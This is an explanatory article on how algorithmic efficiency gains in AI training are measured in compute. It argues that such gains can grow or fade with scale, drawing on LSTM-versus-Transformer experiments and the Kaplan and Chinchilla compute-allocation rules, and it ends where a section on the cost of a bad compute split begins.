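# Scale-dependent gains in AI training and the size of a single insight

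## How training improvements are measured in compute

Language models have improved for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), and find better methods that achieve more with each operation. Researchers usually measure a better method by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. A method that halves the compute counts as a twofold improvement. People have used factors like this to rank single ideas and to measure a decade of progress.

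But the factor can depend heavily on the scale at which it is measured. The best-studied case is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, two designs of neural network. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual choice for language before 2017, processes text one word at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, which it updates at each step. Each step requires the result of the one before, so LSTMs make poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. A Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, connects each word directly to all the words before it, with weights that the network computes afresh for every text. This lets it process every position in a passage at the same time during training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran both designs at small scale. At one level of performance the LSTM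 needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching from an LSTM to an early-style Transformer would reduce the compute needed 352-fold.

Forecasters care about the answer because they disagree over what kind of progress to expect. Some think AI advances through a few large insights ("lumpy" innovation), in which case whoever finds the next one might pull far ahead. Others think it advances through many small improvements ("granular" innovation), which accumulate more predictably and which rivals can match one by one. The record of past improvements is much less useful as evidence in this disagreement if the size of a single improvement can change by a factor of forty with the size of the training run.

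### Loss and scaling laws

Performance in this literature nearly always means loss, a language model's error in predicting text it was not trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

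No model can get the loss down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words could follow "I really like". The loss that no model can remove is called irreducible, and any loss above it is reducible. Irreducible loss is a property of the text, so it should be the same for every model, but researchers can't observe it directly and have to estimate it from fitted curves. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 for their web text, and the published estimates they list for broadly similar data range from 1.68 to 2.01.

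Reducible loss falls with scale in a surprisingly regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in training compute, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute, the scaling law is

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $L_{\infty}$ is the irreducible loss, $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent, which sets how steeply reducible loss falls as compute grows. Plot reducible loss against compute with both axes logarithmic and the law becomes a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

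The exponents are small: with $\alpha = 0.1$, which is close to what several groups have measured for Transformers, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times the compute. A small drop in loss can therefore be equivalent to a very large increase in compute, and small errors in a fitted curve become large errors in a claimed saving. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that slopes can differ between experimental regimes, and treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Extending the line far past the data assumes that the slope stays the same.

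In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers compare themselves on this metric. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This does not show that ideas improved seven times faster, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against calendar date, and later models may have had more compute, better methods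 or both. Raschka asks for the same losses plotted against training FLOP.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute by comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same performance. Suppose an old method needs $10^{20}$ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and a new one needs $5 \times 10^{19}$. The ratio of the two, 2, is the new method's compute-equivalent gain at that loss.

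"Method" here means everything in the training recipe except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network's weights), and the split of the budget between model size and data. Researchers call all of this the training algorithm. One change to it that will come up repeatedly is mixture of experts, which replaces a large block of the Transformer with many smaller ones, the "experts", and a router that sends each word to only a few of them. The model can then hold many more parameters (adjustable weights) than it uses on any one word, so a fixed compute budget can train a larger model.

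The size of a gain depends on the reference algorithm, which is the older method in the comparison, and on the point at which the two algorithms are compared. Gundlach and colleagues make the second dependence explicit with a gain function $f(C)$, defined so that the new algorithm with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old algorithm with compute $C$. A gain reported as a single number is the value of this function at one chosen $C$. Choosing a loss instead of a compute budget is equivalent, since the old algorithm's scaling curve pairs each budget with one loss. If the old algorithm levels off before it reaches the target loss, no amount of compute will get it there, and the gain has no finite value.

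The clean way to measure a gain is to train models with both algorithms and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance threshold. When the algorithms differ in only one component, this is called an ablation. These experiments are expensive at large scale, so researchers look for shortcuts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates gains from techniques that developers add after the main training run. It uses published results in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. If the larger model used five times the training compute and still performed worse, the enhancement has a gain of at least 5. This method requires no new training, but it gives figures only for the model sizes in published results.

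### How a decade of progress became one number

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time, a measure called top-5 accuracy. They took open-source versions of later networks, counted the operations per training image, and multiplied by the number of images each network had to process before it matched AlexNet. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet 25 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, 44 times less. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months. The 44-fold gain compares with an 11-fold gain over the same seven years from Moore's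 law, the long-run trend in computer chips.

The paper acknowledges how much its 44-fold figure depends on details. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the data but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If the original run had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by two to four times, without meaningfully changing their final accuracy. However, a rougher check at a much higher accuracy gave a doubling time of 17 months, nearly the same as the original 16, which is some reassurance that the choice of target did not drive the result. In machine translation, the paper reports a 61-fold gain in three years, from an earlier system to the Transformer.

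They then multiplied the efficiency gain by the growth in compute, a step that many later forecasts repeat. The compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency gain on AlexNet's task had reached 25-fold by 2018. From these figures they estimated a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly how far someone would have had to scale up 2012 methods to get the same results. They labelled this part of the work more speculative than the rest. They also recommended studying the whole curve of performance against compute when a single ratio would be astronomically large.

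For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used statistics in place of retraining. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sources of test text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. Their starting point was a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training data $D$:

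$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, which most of the versions they fitted left out because their data didn't allow a good estimate of it. They then replaced $N$ and $D$ with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date, for instance $N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}$, where $Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ a reference year. A model published a year later therefore performs as if it had somewhat more parameters and training text than it really has. They estimated the growth rates by fitting the equation to the data. Training compute is approximately $6ND$, so adding the growth rates for parameters and data gives the growth rate for effective compute.

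In its preferred model, "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that better algorithms alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The total gain from 2014 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold, which later work usually quotes, often with 2012 as the starting date. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so even on this estimate scaling contributed more than algorithms.

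Both results are now dated, and newer estimates have not converged on a replacement. A newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI surveys estimates for pretraining whose error bars range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess for all of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### The assumption of a constant factor

Converting a measured gain into a rate of progress requires assuming that an improvement multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. In Ho and colleagues' equations, a later publication date raises effective parameters by the same percentage for a very small model as for a very large one. Epoch AI illustrates the same assumption with a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, where a better algorithm shifts the whole line left by a fixed distance without changing its slope.

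The research organisation Forethought, in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), points out that anyone who knew in advance that an improvement had a constant gain would need to test it at only one scale. A small experiment would then give the correct gain for the largest training run in the world. If gains were constant, multiplying hardware growth by algorithmic growth, as Hernandez and Brown did, would also need no correction for scale, and each idea would have a single size relative to a given reference algorithm.

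The assumption also affects the results of a statistical fit. Ho and colleagues modelled the Transformer's contribution as a fixed percentage cut in reducible loss. They estimated a gain of 6.6-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 7.2-fold at $10^{25}$, almost no change across a thousandfold range of compute. But an equation of that form allows the gain to vary little with compute, so the result is weak evidence that the real gain was flat.

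The paper warns that the 22,000-fold extrapolation neglects scale dependence, and reports that no gain of even 10,000-fold appears in the dataset. It also tests versions of the model in which the scaling exponents can change over time, so that progress can steepen the scaling line as well as shift it. Those versions predicted held-out data about as well as the preferred one. The historical data could not show which version was right because newer models typically had both newer algorithms and larger compute budgets. Distinguishing a shift from a change in slope requires experiments that train the old and new algorithms side by side at several scales.

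## Gains that stay constant, grow or fade with scale

Training two algorithms at several scales gives two loss curves, and the gain function $f(C)$ measures the gap between them in compute. Gundlach and colleagues call its value at a single budget a multiplier. They distinguish the two because the function compares two algorithms, while a multiplier compares an algorithm with one particular model. Multipliers can therefore rise from one year's models to the next just because the models got bigger.

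### Three simple shapes

Suppose both algorithms follow scaling laws with the same irreducible loss. Reducible loss is $A\,C^{-a}$ under the old algorithm and $B\,C^{-b}$ under the new one. The new algorithm with compute $C/f$ has to match the old one with compute $C$, so

$$B\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-b} = A\,C^{-a}$$

and solving for $f$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

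How the gain changes with scale depends on the ratio of the exponents. If $a = b$, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new curve is steeper ($b > a$), the gain grows with compute, and if it is shallower ($b < a$), the gain fades. On logarithmic axes, the gain is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is constant only if they are parallel.

Here are three invented cases, with the gain at four budgets in FLOP:

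| Exponents | $10^{18}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{22}$ | $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ($a = b = 0.10$) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New curve steeper ($a = 0.05$, $b = 0.10$) | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| New curve shallower ($a = 0.10$, $b = 0.08$) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

With equal exponents of 0.10, a twofold gain makes the new algorithm's reducible loss about 7% lower than the old one's at every budget. With the steeper curve, the gain grows tenfold for each hundredfold increase in compute. With the shallower curve, a threefold gain at $10^{18}$ FLOP disappears by about $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, above which the new algorithm needs more compute than the old one. A laboratory that tested only at $10^{18}$ FLOP would therefore have adopted an algorithm that needs more than ten times as much compute as the old one at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

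Much smaller differences in slope still matter. With $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.11$, the gain grows 3.5-fold over a millionfold range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which the exponents for Transformers alone ranged from 0.092 to 0.106, so comparing exponents from different papers is weak evidence of whether a gain grows. To find out, experimenters have to train both algorithms on the same data and tune them equally well.

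How fast the gain grows also depends on which algorithm's compute is on the axis. The function $f(C)$ uses the old algorithm's compute, while a developer usually knows the compute of the new run. In the steeper case, a gain of 20 corresponds to a new run of $5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and a gain of 200 to one of $5 \times 10^{19}$. Plotted against the new run's compute, the gain therefore grows tenfold for each tenfold increase in it. That is twice as many orders of magnitude as in the table, though the two underlying curves are the same.

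### Crossings, thresholds, bad splits and plateaus

If two methods' scaling curves are straight lines with different slopes, they cross at some budget, and the method with the steeper curve is worse below it. Nobody notices the crossing if it lies below the smallest experiment anyone runs, but if it lies above the largest one researchers can run, the steeper method looks worse in every test. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for future algorithms, though they don't identify one.

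Some gains may appear only above a threshold. A scaling law holds only once a model has enough data to learn something. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found that image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 photographs per category did roughly as well as random guessing. Comparing two methods in that range would show no difference, even if one did better with more data. Forethought suggests that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has a similar threshold. The method strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded, so it has little to strengthen if the model almost never succeeds. This is plausible, but nobody has measured a gain function for this method.

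The gain from correcting a bad split of the budget between model size and data can fall and then rise as compute grows. Take a toy law in which reducible loss is $N^{-1/3} + D^{-1/3}$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ data, in units that make the best split $N = D$ at every budget. A developer starts at this optimum and then grows the model as $C^{0.7}$ and the data as $C^{0.3}$. Correcting the split is worth as much as multiplying compute by 1.3 after a hundredfold increase in budget, by 2.9 after a ten-thousandfold increase and by 9.5 after a millionfold one. The gains are the same at budgets smaller than the starting point by the same factors, where the rule makes the model too small. The gain therefore falls to 1 at the starting point and rises again beyond it. It never drops below 1, because the corrected split is the best one by construction. Gundlach and colleagues analyse a real change of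 this kind and stress that it depends on scale without being a simple change of exponent.

The old method may also level off above the irreducible loss. As it nears its plateau, the compute that the new method needs to match it approaches a fixed amount. The gain then grows in proportion to $C$, because extra compute lowers the old method's loss by almost nothing. The gain is undefined for any loss below the plateau, since the old method never gets there. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) came close to such a case in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* with lightweight convolutions, which combine nearby words through short sliding filters. Nearly doubling the compute of one large model improved its loss only from 1.76 to 1.75, a level that an ordinary Transformer had reached with about a seventh as much compute. One pair of models isn't enough to tell whether the design had reached a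 plateau or was just badly tuned at that size.

### What sets a scaling exponent

Whether growing gains should be common depends on what determines the exponent. If the data alone determines it, a new architecture can only lower the curve, so every architectural gain is constant.

One argument for this view is geometric. If the data vary along $d$ independent directions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes $2^d$ times as many examples, so error falls slowly when $d$ is large, with an exponent of order $1/d$. According to *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022), this fits the observation that exponents are usually far below 1 and don't seem to depend on network size once the network is large enough. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) reports that switching datasets or adding noise to the inputs strongly changed the exponent, while merging the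 target categories into broader ones did not. However, its theory uses the dimension of the trained network's representation of the data, so an architecture that found a simpler representation could in principle have a steeper curve.

Other theories start from how common different patterns are. If a model learns frequent patterns first and rare ones later, the rate at which frequencies tail off determines how fast the loss falls. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives a data exponent of $(k-1)/k$, where $k$ measures how quickly frequencies tail off. For $k = 1.5$ the predicted exponent is 0.333 and the measured one is 0.340, and the average error over five values of $k$ is about 0.015. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts exponents for real text without fitting any parameters. It measures how fast the correlation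 between two tokens (words or pieces of words) weakens with distance, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable with more context. The predictions matched training runs of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style Transformers on two datasets.

But power laws in the data can't fully explain neural scaling laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes Transformers trained to predict random walks on graphs. Their loss followed power laws even though the data contained no power-law correlations.

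Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer an explanation that makes exponents even harder to change. They argue that three general mechanisms fix them:

- Loss falls with training time to the power one-third, because of how softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, behaves as predictions become confident.
- It falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, because the network packs more features into its internal representation than there are dimensions, and they interfere with each other.
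- It falls in inverse proportion to depth, because successive layers do similar work and average out each other's errors.

If training time is used as a proxy for data, these mechanisms give exponents of one-third for both parameters and data. When loss has separate terms $N^{-\alpha}$ for parameters and $D^{-\beta}$ for data, the best split of a compute budget gives a compute exponent of $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which here is one-sixth. On this account, the architecture and the details of the data affect only the coefficients, so gains would stay constant with scale for every design that keeps the same mechanisms. Liu and Gore list mixture of experts and looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times, among the designs that should not change the exponents.

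Their formula fits three published families of language models well, though the evidence on width and depth is weaker than on training time. They also suggest that the data may set the slope early in training and the general mechanisms later, so the formula could be compatible with the theories based on data. The data exponents predicted from language statistics, 0.14 to 0.19, agree with early training, while later training follows a steeper curve, with an exponent closer to one-third.

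Outside ordinary language modelling, some design choices do change scaling exponents. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, where building the right physical symmetries into the architecture changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. It also cites a theoretical result that networks which learn their own features have better exponents on hard targets, with little change on targets that already suit the network. A review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), warns against treating exponents as universal properties of the data. Some design choices can probably change the exponents in language modelling too.

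### Experiments that found little effect of architecture

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained models on increasingly large subsets of data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time. For word-level language models, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which both carry a memory from word to word, had a data exponent of about 0.066. For models that predict single letters, replacing the standard optimizer with a newer one, Adam, raised the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095 but cut the error by about 5%. With that exponent, using about 1.7 times as much data would also cut the error by 5%, at any scale. They concluded that better models shift the curve without steepening it, and that researchers should be able to search for architectures on small datasets as a result.

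Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern for translation in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*. They trained three designs on up to 512 million English-German sentence pairs: a standard encoder-decoder Transformer, a decoder-only Transformer, and a hybrid with an LSTM decoder. A single exponent of about 0.28 fitted all three. Their coefficients imply that, when data are the bottleneck, the hybrid needs about 8% more data than the standard Transformer to reach any given loss. Filtering the data or adding random errors also didn't change the exponent, whereas input noise did change it in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*.

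Using English sentences produced by a translation model did lower the exponent, to about 0.19. By the same algebra as for compute, each tenfold increase in machine-made data roughly doubles the value of a human translation relative to a machine-made one.

These results are evidence for constant gains, but only over a narrow range of designs. Hestness and colleagues compared recurrent networks with other recurrent networks. Bansal and colleagues tested a hybrid that kept a Transformer encoder, and they caution that the finding may not hold for very different architectures.

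A bigger problem is that both groups measured how loss falls with data, while the compute exponent also depends on how fast model size has to grow with data. In the letter-prediction experiments, the best model size grew as data to the power 0.78 with the standard optimizer and 0.92 with Adam. If compute is proportional to model size times data, the compute exponents are about 0.053 and 0.050, and Adam's advantage shrinks by about a quarter for each hundredfold increase in compute. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody chose the model sizes to make the best use of compute. Still, two methods can have nearly equal data exponents and a gain that changes with compute.

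### Experiments that found an effect

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) of Amazon measured compute exponents directly. They trained LSTMs and Transformers on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next moments of recorded speech. The exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 63.5 times the compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times with a Transformer, and the Transformer's gain over the LSTM doubles with each hundredfold increase in compute. The same irreducible loss fitted both designs, as the derivation of $f(C)$ assumes. The LSTM was better at small sizes, so a small experiment would have favoured the design that does worse at scale. They used one learning-rate schedule for models of every size, so part of the difference in slope may come from tuning.

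Tay and colleagues covered far more designs, training over 100 models of ten architectures with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They found that the slopes differed and that the best architecture changed with scale. The ordinary Transformer had the best slope overall, although it was not always the best at a given size. The Performer, which approximates the Transformer's connections between words using less compute, fell behind most clearly. It needed a little under three times as much compute to match the smallest ordinary Transformer, and even nine times as much was not enough to match the next size up.

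Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, whatever its size, so their curves don't show the best loss for each compute budget. A design that needed longer training or different settings at large sizes would appear to scale badly. They advise discounting their largest mixture-of-experts model because they had scaled it poorly. A gain function based on loss can also look very different from one based on test scores. Larger versions of ALBERT, a Transformer that reuses one set of weights in every layer, had better loss but lower scores on language-understanding tests.

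The newest evidence deals with most of these objections. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tuned the settings and the ratio of data to parameters separately for each architecture, then compared them at equal compute from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP. Their test is whether the gain over a standard Transformer stays flat or rises:

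| Change to the standard Transformer | Gain at $10^{18}$ FLOP | Gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More layers for the same width | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, more layers and growth during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The boundary operator rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an early block. Growth means training a shallower network first, then copying some of its layers partway through training to make it deeper. The gains from both rise with compute. Making the network deeper from the start gives a constant gain, and giving repeated layers their own weights instead of one shared set gives a roughly constant gain.

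Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of its depth a network can use. In a standard Transformer, later layers change the prediction less and less, and early in training the network may not need all its layers. Both kinds of waste plausibly take up a larger share of compute in deeper networks, and the best models get deeper as budgets grow. Removing waste gives a constant gain if its share of compute is fixed and a growing gain if that share increases with scale. An experiment supports this explanation for the boundary operator, whose gain became constant when they made models wider but not deeper as compute increased.

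The version with the boundary operator lost its improvement in exponent when it used the standard Transformer's settings. Unsuitable settings may also explain some earlier findings of "no change in slope", and some apparent differences in slope may come from tuning one design better than another.

The changes in slope are small. A rise from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold range implies an exponent only about 4% larger. Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7 at $10^{25}$ FLOP, a hundred thousand times the compute of their measured comparisons. They checked the fit with a larger run of the growing model, at about $10^{21}$ FLOP, and it did slightly better than predicted. But they trained no standard Transformer at that size, so the gain there still depends on an extrapolated curve.

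This also limits how far the result contradicts Liu and Gore. When they let the time exponent vary freely, their fits ranged from 0.31 to 0.37, too wide a spread to reveal a 4% difference in slope. Chen and colleagues tested too narrow a range of budgets to distinguish a permanently steeper curve from a coefficient that is still drifting, because both would produce the same rising gain over that range.

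## Two gains that grew with compute: the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling

The gains that Chen and colleagues measured rose by a fifth or less over a hundredfold range of compute. The gains from two older changes appear to have grown much faster. One change is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The other is a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of notable models in 2023, these two changes account for most of the efficiency gains they can trace. They estimated the gain from Transformers using small experiments and a long extrapolation, and calculated the gain from the 2022 correction using another group's scaling law.

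### Small experiments on three designs

They trained three families of models to predict text from C4, a large collection of web pages:

- The Modern Transformer uses components that were standard by about 2023.
- The Retro Transformer reverts four of them to older versions: the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word positions, and the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.
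- The LSTM has a single layer and mostly follows a strong recipe from 2017, just before Transformers took over.

The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 graphics chips. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters.

A learning rate that suits one design can ruin another, so they tuned each family separately. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, in short runs on 5% of the recommended amount of data, and fitted a parabola to the losses at each width to find the best rate. They then fitted a power law to these best rates and used it to set the learning rate for every model in the main experiment. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that every run would reach the point where its model size was the most efficient choice.

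With an irreducible loss of 1.9, each family's reducible loss closely followed a power law $A\,C^{-\alpha}$:

| Family | Coefficient $A$ | Exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The two Transformer curves are almost parallel, and the LSTM's is clearly shallower. By the formula for $f(C)$ derived earlier, the Modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as the LSTM's compute to the power $1 - 0.067/0.093 = 0.28$, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in that compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between the two Transformers as negligible. But over seven orders of magnitude of compute, a difference of 0.004 between the exponents of two curves would double a gain.

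The Modern Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about $10^{15}$ FLOP, and the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match it. To reach 4.4, the LSTM needs 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. Both figures come from the fitted lines, but the first is much closer to a measurement, because LSTMs in the experiment reached 5.3 and the individual training curves give a similar, 5.9-fold gap. The largest LSTM run used about $10^{17}$ FLOP, where the fitted loss is about 4.8. An LSTM would need several times more compute than that to reach 4.4, so the 29-fold gap depends on extending the LSTM's line past the data.

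### Extending the lines to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues take $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP as the training budget of a notable model in 2023. They hold the Transformer at that budget and calculate how much compute an LSTM would need to match it:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with the 2020 split of compute | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 split to 2022 split | 3.7 | 16% |
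| All other innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because gains multiply, so a hundredfold gain counts as two tenfold ones. On this measure, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues originally reported a total of 6,930, which is still the figure in their conference abstract. Commentaries by Epoch AI and Forethought quote figures from that first version. The November 2026 revision halved the total, but the share of the first two changes hardly moved.

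To match a Transformer trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, an LSTM would need more than a thousand times that budget, or roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the paper's experiment. The comparison is made at a loss of about 2.7, but no LSTM in the experiment got much below 4.8. The Epoch AI essay criticizes the paper for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", but that is only the distance from the largest LSTM run to the 2023 budget.

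### Two rules for dividing a compute budget

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes compute $C \approx 6ND$, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data only as $C^{0.27}$. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. Large models learned more from each token, so it seemed best to train very large models and stop long before they had learned all they could.

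Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on the same number, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a very different rule. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First they took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Finally they fitted an equation for loss to all the runs. The three methods found that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively.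 Parameters and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of documents. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on some of the test material, so they put more weight on other tests, such as MMLU. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so some of its advantage may not come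 from the balance of parameters and data. But in a separate comparison at $10^{21}$ FLOP, a model of the size they recommended also clearly outperformed one of the size given by Kaplan's rule.

### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. When they measured a model's loss partway through, its learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made training on less data look less effective than it is.

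This explanation is reasonable, but later experiments found that it accounts for little of the error. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the original mistake and then removed its causes one by one. They used over 900 training runs on two datasets, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters:

| Change to the experiment | Exponent for the best model size |
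|---|---|
| Reproduction of the original setup | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw data gave 0.88, which they then adjusted for batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each weight update.

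The final layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, which makes the best model size appear to rise faster with compute than it does.

The warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models should have finished training before the warmup ended, but had to continue past it. This made small compute budgets seem to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

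A fixed batch size caused a similar problem. At half a million tokens per update, the best models for small budgets got only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. The runs in the last row of the table used no learning-rate decay, so the decay that Hoffmann and colleagues emphasised is not necessary for their rule.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, because excluding them gave cleaner trends. Embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters in a large model but can be most of them in a small one. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss equation to simulate 20 models in the original size range, and left the embeddings out of the count. This gave an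 exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the equation implies 0.46 to 0.51. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

The two papers disagree about how much of the error counting alone explains. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the count removed less than half of the error in the raw exponent, while Pearce and Song started from the adjusted figure of 0.73 and needed little else to explain the discrepancy. Both found that the choice of learning-rate decay mattered little. In both accounts, the errors were worst for the smallest models, so they tilted the fitted line instead of just shifting it. The tilt led to a large error when developers extended the line to models a hundred times bigger.

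### What the wrong split costs

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the cost from the loss equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

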